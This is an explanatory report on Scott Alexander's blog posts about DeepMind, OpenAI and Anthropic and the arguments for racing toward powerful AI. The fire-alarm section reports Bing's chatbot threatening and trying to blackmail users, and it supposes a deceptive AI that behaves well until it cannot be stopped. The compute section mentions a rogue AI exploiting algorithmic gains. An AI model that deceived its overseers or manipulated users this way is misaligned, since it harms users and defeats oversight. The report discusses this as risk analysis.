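# Astral Codex Ten on frontier AI companies and their reasons for racing

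## The blog, its author and the companies it judges

Astral Codex Ten is a blog about science, medicine, politics and artificial intelligence. Its author, Scott Alexander, is a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who writes under his first and middle names (his surname is Siskind). He launched its predecessor, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013, took it down in June 2020 during a dispute with the *New York Times*, and started Astral Codex Ten on the newsletter platform Substack in January 2021.

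For about a decade Alexander has written about a handful of companies whose leaders say that AI could be catastrophic but build it anyway. He shares their fear and has accused some of the companies of making the danger worse, but he has also argued that people who worry about AI should stay on good terms with them. Lately he has defended their sincerity. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) observed that the companies' warnings had grown more dire and now included proposals that developers coordinate to slow AI progress. He rejected the popular theory that the warnings are a scheme to raise share prices or to get smaller competitors banned. If the warnings are sincere, though, it is fair to ask why the companies keep building AI.

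Alexander's opinion on that question carries weight because of who reads him. Slate Star Codex was a main venue for the rationalists, a community around the forum LessWrong that is interested in sound reasoning and began to worry about AI early. Many of them also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, including reducing the risk from AI. When Rethink Charity surveyed effective altruists in 2017 about how they had first heard of the movement, the blog came fourth, just above 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives them career advice. Readers hold regular meetups in about two hundred cities. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has praised the blog as essential reading in the tech industry.

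The AI companies hired many of their safety researchers from these two communities, which also supplied much of Anthropic's early money. So some of the people reading Alexander on OpenAI or Anthropic are deciding whether to work there, or whether to fund someone who lobbies against them. Alexander also gives money away through a program called ACX Grants. It is hard to know how often his posts change a career or a grant.

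### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as a human across most tasks. In 2026 Alexander tied this vague term to a measurable threshold, AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs," and gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and capabilities research is the work of making them more powerful. The companies in this report do both and see no contradiction, just as an aircraft maker sees none between designing planes and keeping them from crashing. Many people in AI safety think the comparison fails because engineers know how to keep a plane in the air, while nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. If an unaligned one could end the world, they argue, it makes sense to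 delay superintelligence until somebody knows how to align it.

Many AI researchers share this worry. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander uses the survey to show that the alarm does not come only from people with something to sell. The survey supports that point, but it provides little evidence of whether the estimates are right, since no one has a track record at predicting extinction.

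Much of the dispute involves two more terms. A timeline is the time expected to remain before AI becomes dangerous. If alignment research needs twenty years and the timeline is ten, the research comes too late, so anything that brings powerful AI forward leaves safety researchers less time. A race dynamic is competition to be first that leaves each developer less time for safety. It arises when several companies or governments are close behind one another and each believes the winner will take most of the profit or power. A developer that stops for a year to study its system loses to a rival that did not stop. Each therefore does the safety work its product needs to function and puts off the slower, more theoretical kind. This can happen even though the developers may all prefer that everyone be careful.

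People in AI policy used to hope that the first developer would have a long lead over the second. A team three years ahead could spend two of those years checking its work. But someone has to build the leading company, and people who were afraid of AI chose to do it.

### How DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and worried about its dangers before the company existed. Hassabis has said that as superintelligence gets close, it might be best to pause work on performance and have the world's best mathematicians study the systems in minute detail. The early investors included Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who later funded a lot of AI safety work. According to Alexander's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* (2025), DeepMind then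 ran short of money for computing power and sold itself to Google in 2014.

The sale alarmed Musk, who did not trust Google, or any corporation, with AGI. In December 2015 he, Altman and several others started OpenAI as a nonprofit, with a mission to build safe AGI "for the benefit of humanity." Musk gave $44 million. Altman had openly said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Researchers were discovering scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and more compute (the computing power used to train and run them). Building such models soon cost far more than donors could give, and Altman wanted a for-profit arm that could take investment. Musk says he objected to the profit motive, while Altman says Musk accepted it but wanted to be in charge. Musk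 left, OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft became its main backer.

In 2021 a group of researchers and managers left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they wanted an even more safety-conscious company. They included Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, his sister Daniela, its president, and Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's head of policy. Several of Alexander's remarks on the company, collected on the *Anthropic* page of a third-party index of the blog, concern money. The first investors included Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX led a $580 million round in 2022, some months before collapsing. Alexander wrote that most of that sum came from rationalists and effective altruists whom the safety pitch had convinced. Several of the founders were effective altruists themselves, though he said he could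 not tell whether Dario Amodei was one.

In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Alexander was not surprised. He wrote that a few true believers had founded the early startups and gathered the talent, that the big technology companies arrived late and needed that talent, and that the startups needed money to keep scaling. DeepMind had already made a deal with Google, and OpenAI with Microsoft, so Anthropic was the last holdout.

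Two of the three companies were started by people who distrusted whoever was ahead of them, Google in the first case and OpenAI in the second. People disagree about whether this helped or merely sped up the race, but less about whether the founders were sincere. Alexander argues that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, in many cases before they worked in the industry, and Legg's thesis, which is older than DeepMind, supports this. That is a good answer to the charge that the fear was a marketing device, but it doesn't settle whether sincerely frightened people made a wise decision, or whether they would make the same one now that there is so much more money involved.

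### Alexander's ties to the people he judges

Alexander writes in *Statement on New York Times Article* (2021) that he has never personally been involved in the tech industry. He does have close social ties to it. He writes about AI safety as a member of the AI safety camp, and in 2022 he described DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that "take our arguments seriously." A year later, to show how far effective altruists had shaped Anthropic, he went through the author list of one of its papers and, as an outsider could not have done from the names, recognized at least eight of them as EAs, along with four members of the team that studies the inner workings of its models.

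The closeness also affects what he can find out. For *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an essay on OpenAI's attempt to change its corporate form, he publicly asked for experts and relied on one who had studied the matter in depth but was "not an insider." For the same essay, he had "a source close to Anthropic" who explained why that company was having trouble finding trustees. One essay is thin evidence, but a writer will probably find a company easier to excuse when he hears its reasons from someone close to it.

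Alexander has a different reason to be grateful to Altman, who defended him in a dispute with the *New York Times*. In early 2020 Alexander learned that the paper planned an article about him and meant to print his full name. He objected, saying that patients should not be able to read their psychiatrist's daily thoughts and that he feared for his safety. When the paper kept to its plan, he deleted the blog. Supporters organized a petition, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, urging the editors to respect his wish, and thousands signed. He eventually quit his job, published his own name and began blogging again. The article, which he considered retaliation, appeared three weeks later, in February 2021. Altman and Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, were the two people the *Times* quoted in his defense. Alexander disclosed this in *Links for May 2024*, adding, "I remain grateful to both of them."

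The disclosure comes in the middle of a long item about OpenAI's bad month, directly after Alexander reports Piper's finding that Altman's signature was on documents that let the company take back equity from former employees who criticized it. Alexander's gratitude did not stop him from reporting this, or from criticizing others who had supported him. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, was an early signatory of the petition, and Alexander thanked him by name in 2021. Five years later, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable."

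The third tie is Alexander's work with Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who in 2021 published a forecast of the next five years of AI that turned out unusually well. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo, but he left in protest in 2024 and refused to promise silence about the company, even though he expected the refusal to cost him 85 percent of his net worth. That May, Alexander wrote that decisions like this "occasionally change the course of history." By October Alexander was volunteering part-time for Kokotajlo's new organization, the AI Futures Project. Its main product was AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI agents learn to speed up AI research itself, superintelligence follows by early 2028, and a contest between the United States and China leads both to cut corners on safety. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says he did some of the writing and publicity and can take no credit for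 the forecast. He hoped his "celebrity" would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. Alexander's own median date was later than the scenario's.

In the same post he introduces a teammate, Jonas Vollmer, as a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic. Alexander cites the investment as proof that the firm is good at forecasting, though a newspaper would have mentioned it as a possible conflict of interest.

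These ties could bias Alexander in different directions. Altman's kindness is a reason to go easy on OpenAI, and the friendship with Kokotajlo is a reason to be hard on it. The friendship cannot fully explain Alexander's criticism of the company, because he published his main essay against its strategy in early 2023, more than a year before the two men worked together. His ties to Anthropic deserve more suspicion, because the shared community and a colleague's investment both favor leniency, and he has no known grievance to offset them.

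### The kinds of text

Alexander's views on these companies are spread across posts that vary widely in substance. The index page *Anthropic* lists 46 posts that mention the company between December 2021 and April 2026. Twelve are link posts, five are open threads (short notices above a comment section), and two are prediction-market columns. Most of the rest are essays, and a few are jokes. A companion page, *Altman*, lists only seven posts, one of them a satirical story about a party.

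The essays are where he argues at length, answers objections and commits to a position. Some begin with an "epistemic status," a note on how confident he is in what follows. Even here, readers have to allow for his humor. In the essay on OpenAI's restructuring, he jokingly names the hypothetical new company "Altman Skulduggery, Inc." so that he can abbreviate it to ASI, the usual initials for artificial superintelligence. The name should not be read as a finding of fraud.

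A link post is a numbered list of things Alexander came across that month, with a sentence or a few paragraphs on each. In *Links for May 2024*, the first item is about a Christian revival and the OpenAI item is number 24. Alexander warns at the top that he has not verified each link and that readers usually find two or three to be wrong or misleading. Link posts are therefore poor evidence for the events they describe, though they are useful for dating his reactions. He corrects errors as he learns of them, so the text on the site may differ from what subscribers first received by email.

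Alexander's "Mantic Monday" columns discuss prediction markets, whose prices serve as estimates of how likely events are. A company may appear in a column only because people are betting on it. A December 2023 column shows a market on why OpenAI's board had fired Altman, with 1.7 million in play money at stake. Alexander concludes that markets for "why" questions are hard to design, and he passes no judgment on the firing.

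Guest posts give other people's opinions, which he does not necessarily share. His posts on X and his comments on forums give his own, but he writes them quickly, usually in reply to somebody, and they are easy to misread without the rest of the exchange. In June 2026 he set out his beliefs in one place, in *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026), because he had just had "a minor spat" with someone who misinterpreted them.

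## The companies' case for building powerful AI quickly

Sam Altman explained OpenAI's position in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published on February 24, 2023, three months after the company released ChatGPT. He accepted that AGI would bring a serious risk of misuse, accidents and social disruption. But he thought its benefits were so large that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable, so society and AGI's developers would have to work out how to get it right.

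### OpenAI's statement of 2023

Altman's plan was to release AI gradually. If a company worked in secret until it had AGI, everyone else would encounter the technology all at once, and the company might get only one chance to make it safe. Releasing a series of weaker systems first would let people learn what goes wrong while mistakes still do little harm. It would also give legislators time to write rules, and workers and businesses time to adjust.

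Altman applied the same reasoning to alignment. He wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from studying its most capable models, so he rejected the idea that safety and capabilities were separate subjects. In the short term, the company planned to use AI to help people check the output of more complex models. Later, it hoped to use AI to propose new alignment techniques. He added the condition that progress in safety had to increase relative to progress in capabilities.

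The argument so far supports releasing AI in stages, even if the stages were ten years apart. Altman's reason for hurrying concerns two unknowns, how soon AGI will arrive and how quickly the first AGI will lead to much more powerful systems (the "takeoff"). He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff leaves time to find and fix safety problems by experiment. He argued that an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less of a "compute overhang," a stock of powerful computers that a sudden improvement in software could exploit. He also thought coordination would be easier for developers if AGI came soon, but he gave no reason. He may have meant that fewer developers would be involved.

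Altman promised that OpenAI would become more cautious as AGI approached, and would change its plans for continuous release if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits. He wanted companies like his to undergo independent audits before releasing new systems. He thought that "at some point" outsiders might also need to review a system before its training began, and the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased their compute. He favored public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and he wanted major governments to know about training runs above a certain size.

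Most of these proposals had no date or triggering condition. The closest to one was in OpenAI's Charter, an earlier document that Altman referred to. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Typically, this would apply to a project with a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

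### Anthropic's reason for working at the frontier

Altman thanked several outsiders for reviewing drafts, including Jack Clark of Anthropic. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own case, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It mainly argues that safety researchers need access to the strongest models, whereas Altman had written mostly about society's need to adjust.

Anthropic gave four reasons. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also have to learn how a method's results change as models grow, because the models they worry about do not exist yet. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence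 of it. It thought renting access to somebody else's model would not be enough, because researchers have to develop a model themselves to retrain it or study its inner workings.

Anthropic admitted that it was in a difficult position. Research meant to improve safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It tried to limit the damage by generally not publishing its capabilities research. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

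Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be. If it was easy, the company's existence would matter little. If it was hard but possible, Anthropic hoped to find the methods and spread them. If it was practically impossible, the company's job would be to use its work on frontier models to collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

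Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) put the case more briefly in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They called the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Commercial success is part of the bet because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. They also wrote that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic is therefore defending its decision to take part rather than the industry's pace. This defense depends heavily on the assumption that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic takes part. That assumption would be wrong, at least about the schedule,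 if Anthropic's participation made powerful AI arrive sooner or made it harder for governments to stop.

Anthropic tried to weigh this up in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). The benefits it listed were useful applications in fields such as medicine, credible information for policymakers, and safety practices made cheap enough for competitors to copy. It conceded that it might also be speeding up other developers, who could train their models on Claude's output or work out its methods. Its sales could attract investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computers could lead suppliers to build more. Anthropic wrote that it was not obvious whether faster AI development raised or lowered the total risk, and it did not quantify the effect. It still concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test," mainly because it judged the direct risks from its own models to be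 low.

That judgment is open to dispute. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on AI that automates research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic used as evidence. But even a perfect survey would have left out the largest effect, which is on how fast everyone else develops AI.

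In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but argued that one company pausing alone would only change who was in front.

### The race argument

Alexander thought Altman's statement left something out. If OpenAI wanted society to adapt to each system, it could release one, wait until people had adapted, and then release the next, but it was releasing them within months of one another. In March 2023, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he tried to supply the missing reasons. He had not asked the company, and he called his reconstructions "guesses" based on debates he had heard.

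Alexander came up with three arguments for building powerful AI quickly. According to all three, fast progress now shortens the timeline, which he calls "burning timeline," but provides some extra time later, when it is more useful. He doubted that the extra time would materialize.

The race argument has four steps:

1. Alignment researchers learn more from strong AI than from weak AI. In the 1970s they could have studied only industrial robot arms, which would have taught them nothing useful.
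2. "The good people," by which the person making the argument usually means himself, are about two years ahead of "the bad people," usually Mark Zuckerberg, China or both.
3. The good people can slow down for two years before the others catch up, but they can do it only once.
4. They should therefore save the slowdown until just before AI becomes dangerous, in perhaps five or ten years, and go at full speed until then.

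Suppose the leader could build dangerous AI in eight years, and its rivals in ten. If the leader pauses now for two years, researchers get two extra years to study problems like how to keep chatbots from saying bad words. The rivals catch up, and dangerous AI arrives in year ten. If the leader instead goes at full speed until year eight, it can pause for two years just before its AI becomes dangerous. Dangerous AI still arrives in year ten, but researchers learn a lot more because they spend the pause studying systems that are almost able to invent superweapons.

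But the example assumes that the leader doesn't speed up its rivals. If investors learn from the leader's products what is profitable, and rivals learn from its models what works, the rivals might need only eight and a half years. The leader's final pause would then shrink from two years to six months, and dangerous AI would arrive eighteen months sooner. Anthropic has listed ways it may be helping other developers, and each could have this effect.

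The leader must also want to stop when the time comes, despite having the most valuable product in the world, rivals closing in, and investors who have waited years for a return. It would need to recognize when AI was about to become dangerous. The careful people would also need to be in the lead at that point, and having led eight years earlier doesn't guarantee that.

Suppose a year with near-dangerous systems teaches researchers as much as five years with chatbots. Two late years are then worth ten early ones. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the leader still has its lead and uses it to stop, the expected value falls to two early years, the same as if the leader had stopped at the start. The multiplier of five is invented, but in general, stopping later is better only if the chance of success is greater than one divided by the multiplier. Someone who thinks late research is a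 hundred times more valuable can accept a chance of success only slightly above 1%.

Anthropic's four reasons for studying frontier models all suggest that studying them is much more useful than studying weaker ones. Alexander replied that the alignment researchers he knew already had more than enough to do with existing models. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic also listed ways that acceleration could make AI riskier, including that faster progress leaves less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. The research value of strong systems can therefore support arguments both for and against acceleration, since a company that races to build them benefits from that value only if it then stops to study them.

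### The compute argument

Alexander's second reconstruction concerns the period between AI that is somewhat smarter than people and AI that is much smarter. Using IQ as a loose shorthand, he wrote that people could probably handle an AI with an IQ of 200, but perhaps not one with an IQ of 1,000. The less intelligent AI would be ideal for alignment research, because it would be capable enough to show dangerous behavior and might be cooperative enough to help with the research. So the aim is to make the period between the two as long as possible.

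Developers can improve AI by buying more compute or by finding better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computers. Buying more compute is slow and hard to hide. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers will need a while to raise $1 billion for the next set, and if a terrorist group or a rogue AI placed an order that size with the chipmaker Nvidia, somebody would notice. A better algorithm is only an idea, so an AI could put it to use overnight on machines it already has.

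The argument is that doing a lot of AI research now uses up the easy improvements that could otherwise cause a sudden jump later. Suppose that when the IQ 200 system appears, researchers have left enough of these improvements undiscovered to make computers a hundred times more effective for AI. The system finds them, and its $100 million worth of computers can now do the work of $10 billion worth, with no new chips. If only a doubling were left to find, the system would get the equivalent of $200 million and would have to buy the rest, slowly and in public.

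The companies' publications support this guess well. Altman's remark about a compute overhang is similar, although he wanted AGI to arrive before computers became plentiful, while in Alexander's version the goal is for people to find the algorithms before an AI does. Anthropic also listed scarce hardware as one reason acceleration might reduce risk, since advanced AI that arrives earlier would have fewer computers to use.

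The compute argument works only if the easy improvements run out and human researchers can find them first, and neither is certain. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 another made it about 52 times faster; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so nobody should expect to train a real frontier model 52 times faster. But the test does suggest that AI systems have become very good at finding the kind of improvement that the argument requires people to have exhausted.

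This case also depends on compute staying scarce, and the companies are working hard to make it abundant. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman defended buying "huge amounts of compute" while revenue was relatively small, and building data centers around the world, as steps toward prosperity for everyone. He could answer that computers already training AI are not sitting idle until better software arrives. Still, an AI that discovers a better algorithm will have far more machines to run it on if the world is full of data centers.

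The last requirement is that people can see who is building what. In a footnote to his 2023 statement, Altman called it a gift that AGI would apparently need so much compute that the world would know who was working on it. Three years later, Favaro and Clark warned that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos. They may both be right, because a company can't easily hide an enormous data center but may be able to hide what its computers are doing.

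### The fire alarm argument

Alexander's third guess starts from February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, threatened some users and tried to blackmail them. Nobody was hurt, and people laughed it off. He supposed that a stronger AI would eventually do something too serious to laugh off, such as killing a few people with a drone. The public would then agree that AI was dangerous, more of the world's best scientists might move into alignment, and the companies might agree to a truce.

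If the frightening incident comes five years before AI that can end the world, there is time for a serious response, but if it comes five months before, there may not be. The argument is that going fast now could lengthen this interval, but that claim depends on the other two arguments and fails if they do. A faster pace by itself brings both events forward and might well bring them closer together.

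It also requires an incident bad enough to change minds but small enough to survive. There may be no such incident, since a capable and deceptive AI would have reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Governments and companies would also have to react sensibly, but they might ignore the incident or make things worse.

The companies don't make this argument in any of the statements discussed here, and it would be awkward for a company to say publicly that it hoped for a useful disaster. Anthropic's plan to sound the alarm has a similar purpose, but it relies on researchers running experiments to look for dangerous behavior before it hurts anyone.

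Small warnings have already occurred, with modest results. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plan to release one especially powerful internal model but was not slowing development broadly. These incidents were nothing like a lethal drone attack, so they do not refute the argument, but they make it harder to assume that companies will slow down as soon as the warnings begin.

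### OpenAI's plan of June 2026

Altman still defends gradual release. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, he traced the idea to OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model. He now considers that worry misplaced but credits it with leading the company to one of its most important discoveries. He also expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

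On June 8 he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the company's current case in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They named three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up science and economic growth, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI." They believe that by March 2028, AI systems working with the company's staff may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research.

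The safety case now centers on the automated researcher. Altman and Pachocki argued that alignment is a hard research problem, and that people will not make enough progress on it without AI systems that can test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. Altman had mentioned this in 2023 as a longer-term hope. Anthropic, a competitor, published an experiment in April 2026 that provides some evidence for it. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored each solution between a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring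 rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

An AI that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too, and capabilities research is often easier to score. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They did not say how OpenAI would divide this work between safety and capabilities, so it is unclear whether the plan meets Altman's 2023 condition that safety should gain on capabilities. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the compute argument, in which AI that rapidly improves AI is something to prepare for and preferably delay.

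Altman and Pachocki's other main argument is that the future will be safer if many people, companies and countries have advanced AI than if a few institutions control it. This gives them a reason to make AI cheap and abundant quickly. Altman had made the same point more briefly in 2023. The argument is in tension with the race argument, in which safety depends on a few careful people staying well ahead of everyone else and then using their lead to stop. A company that spreads its best technology as widely as possible will have trouble keeping such a lead.

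The new plan also leaves less of the decision to slow down to OpenAI. In 2023 Altman had discussed audits and limits on the growth of compute, and had said OpenAI would change its release plans if the risks became too great. In June 2026 he and Pachocki mentioned neither audits nor compute limits. They called instead for an international organization that could coordinate the leading developers and make it possible to slow frontier AI "when needed," because it is hard for any one developer to escape commercial and national competition. Anthropic had said much the same four days earlier, and both companies intend to keep building until a coordinated slowdown is possible.

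## Alexander's case that OpenAI was using up the time for safety work

In March 2023 Alexander responded to Altman's statement with an Astral Codex Ten post that opens with an imaginary ExxonMobil press release. In it, the oil company calls preventing climate change a core value and says it has consulted the world's top environmental activists. It promises to do everything they recommend once climate change "starts to be a real threat," and it even makes some firm commitments.

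Alexander wrote that an environmentalist would be pleased at first, but would then ask whether there is a single, easily noticed point at which climate change becomes a threat, whether that point is still in the future, and whether the company will keep pumping oil until then. The environmentalist would also worry that even honest managers would keep waiting for a final proof that never comes, so that they don't have to stop.

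Alexander felt the same way about OpenAI. He thought Altman's statement was very good, but Altman did not apologize for what the company had done so far or plan to stop. He promised that OpenAI would get everything right later.

The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, who wrote that OpenAI was already becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI. But the question about an easily noticed point is a good one. Altman expected the first AGI to be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence." OpenAI later wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment but no longer did. That may well be right, but a company that expects no sudden moment needs some other way to know when the dangerous period has begun.

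Alexander also explained where his comparison breaks down. Every bit of warming adds harm, whereas AI may do little harm until it reaches some level of ability. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had not hurt anyone, and he expected that its successor, GPT-4, probably wouldn't either. An AI company, unlike an oil company, could therefore have a coherent reason to move fast now and be careful later. He replied that even harmless chatbots use up the time left for safety work.

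### From twenty years to eight

Alexander took his figures from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. In 2022 its forecasters expected human-like AI in 2040 and superintelligence around 2043, which gave alignment researchers about twenty years. Then OpenAI put a lot of money into AI and advanced the state of the art. By the time he wrote, the forecast for superintelligence was 2031, which left the researchers eight years.

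In Alexander's revised oil story, environmentalists are working on a plan to have solar power ready by 2045 when ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that will put every major city underwater by 2031. The invention hasn't drowned anyone yet, but solar power will now arrive fourteen years too late, and a nice statement from the company would not make up for that.

In the race argument, the leading company goes fast now so that it can pause for two years just before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose, to use an example that is not in Alexander's essay, that OpenAI used up twelve early years to gain those two late ones. Each late year would have to be worth more than six early years for the trade to be worthwhile. If there were only a one-in-five chance of getting the two late years, each would have to be worth more than thirty early years.

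### How much of the shift OpenAI caused

The illustration attributes all twelve years to OpenAI, which is surely too many. Alexander called the forecasters' move from 2043 to 2031 "kind of like an over-update," meaning that they had overreacted. Forecasts can also move earlier because forecasters learn that AI was always going to arrive sooner, even if no company sped it up.

One of Alexander's readers explained the difference with a story about a diamond mine with a portal to hell somewhere beneath it. A miner digs ten feet and breaks into a cavern a thousand feet deep. Everyone's estimate of the distance to hell drops, and the priests blame him for bringing hell a thousand feet closer. But he removed only ten feet of dirt, and the estimates would have dropped just as much if he had found the cavern with radar, without digging.

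Some forecasters do seem to have been learning about the cavern. Matthew Barnett, who had offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon, reported in *Updating my AI timelines* that he had changed his mind substantially, partly because he now thought language models faced lower barriers than he had believed. In *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?*, Leong (2022) put that question to effective altruists, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford replied that GPT-3 could already do almost everything ChatGPT did, with more effort from the user. If so, anyone who revised a forecast because of ChatGPT was partly responding to abilities that GPT-3 already had.

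By 2026, Alexander gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, so a forecast of superintelligence in 2031 no longer looks like much of an overreaction. It is quite possible that the 2043 date was wrong and that researchers never had twenty years.

The diamond story leaves out the other miners, who will soon come to dig too when they see one miner return with diamonds. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release, and investors and competitors noticed.

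Two people who knew the field well had already tried to estimate the size of this effect in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post by Paul Christiano. Christiano, who ran an alignment team at OpenAI until 2021, had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people rate highly. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment. That was 2 to 5 percent of his estimate for all AI investment in 2023, which was $200 billion to $500 billion.

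Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by a week or two. Allowing for other effects, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it would go directly toward AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and he estimated that AGI would have come 8 to 16 weeks later without the release.

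Both men were estimating the effect of one product, while Alexander was complaining about eight years of company policy. In a separate discussion that May, another member of the same community estimated that the world would have waited three to seven years for something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not bet on RLHF and on scaling up its early models, but admitted to "eyeballing" the figure.

The table repeats the illustration for different amounts of lost time. The last two columns show how many early years each late year must be worth for the trade to be beneficial.

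| Time OpenAI used up | If the two late years are certain | If there is a one-in-five chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years (the whole shift) | 6 | 30 |
| 6 years (half of it) | 3 | 15 |
| 3 years (a quarter of it) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 16 weeks (Habryka's upper figure for ChatGPT) | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 4 weeks (Christiano's upper figure for ChatGPT) | 0.04 | 0.2 |

If OpenAI used up only a few weeks, almost any chance of a useful pause later would justify the loss, and Alexander's complaint is mostly answered. If it used up three years or more, the loss was justified only if OpenAI had a good chance of getting the pause, or if late years were many times more valuable than early ones. The estimate for the company as a whole seems more relevant than the one for ChatGPT, since Alexander was objecting to OpenAI's whole strategy, but it is also less reliable.

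### Gradual release in practice

Altman's main public argument was about gradualism. Alexander argued that a company that really believed in gradualism would release each AI only after society had fully adapted to the previous one and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within a few months. (It did so on March 14.) Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these, or that researchers had done more than begin to study them. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not work in secret and release everything at once, and plenty of plans were better than either approach.

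No technology could pass this test if it were taken literally. As one reader pointed out, society has not fully adapted to sugar, cars or social media. Alexander would have done better to ask for something weaker, such as a fixed period for outside researchers to study each model before the next one comes out. OpenAI had also shown some restraint that he didn't know about, spending about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after it finished training the model in August 2022. But it launched ChatGPT and supplied Microsoft in those months, so the public saw three major systems in less than four months. Even a much weaker test would have been hard to pass at that speed.

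### His answers to the arguments for speed

Alexander gave three arguments on the companies' behalf for going fast, about the race, compute and a "fire alarm" that would alert people to the danger. He answered them together, writing that using up time early makes sense only under three conditions, all of which he doubted: it buys time later, a little late time is worth a lot of early time, and everyone involved then does their part.

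His evidence on the first point was that leads had not lasted. He wrote that DeepMind had thought it was establishing a lead in 2008 (the company actually dates from 2010), but OpenAI had caught up. At least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models a few months after OpenAI produced GPT, and little-known startups had Stable Diffusion and Midjourney a few months after it produced the image generator DALL-E. He concluded that OpenAI had moved everyone forward together and "burned timelines for no reason."

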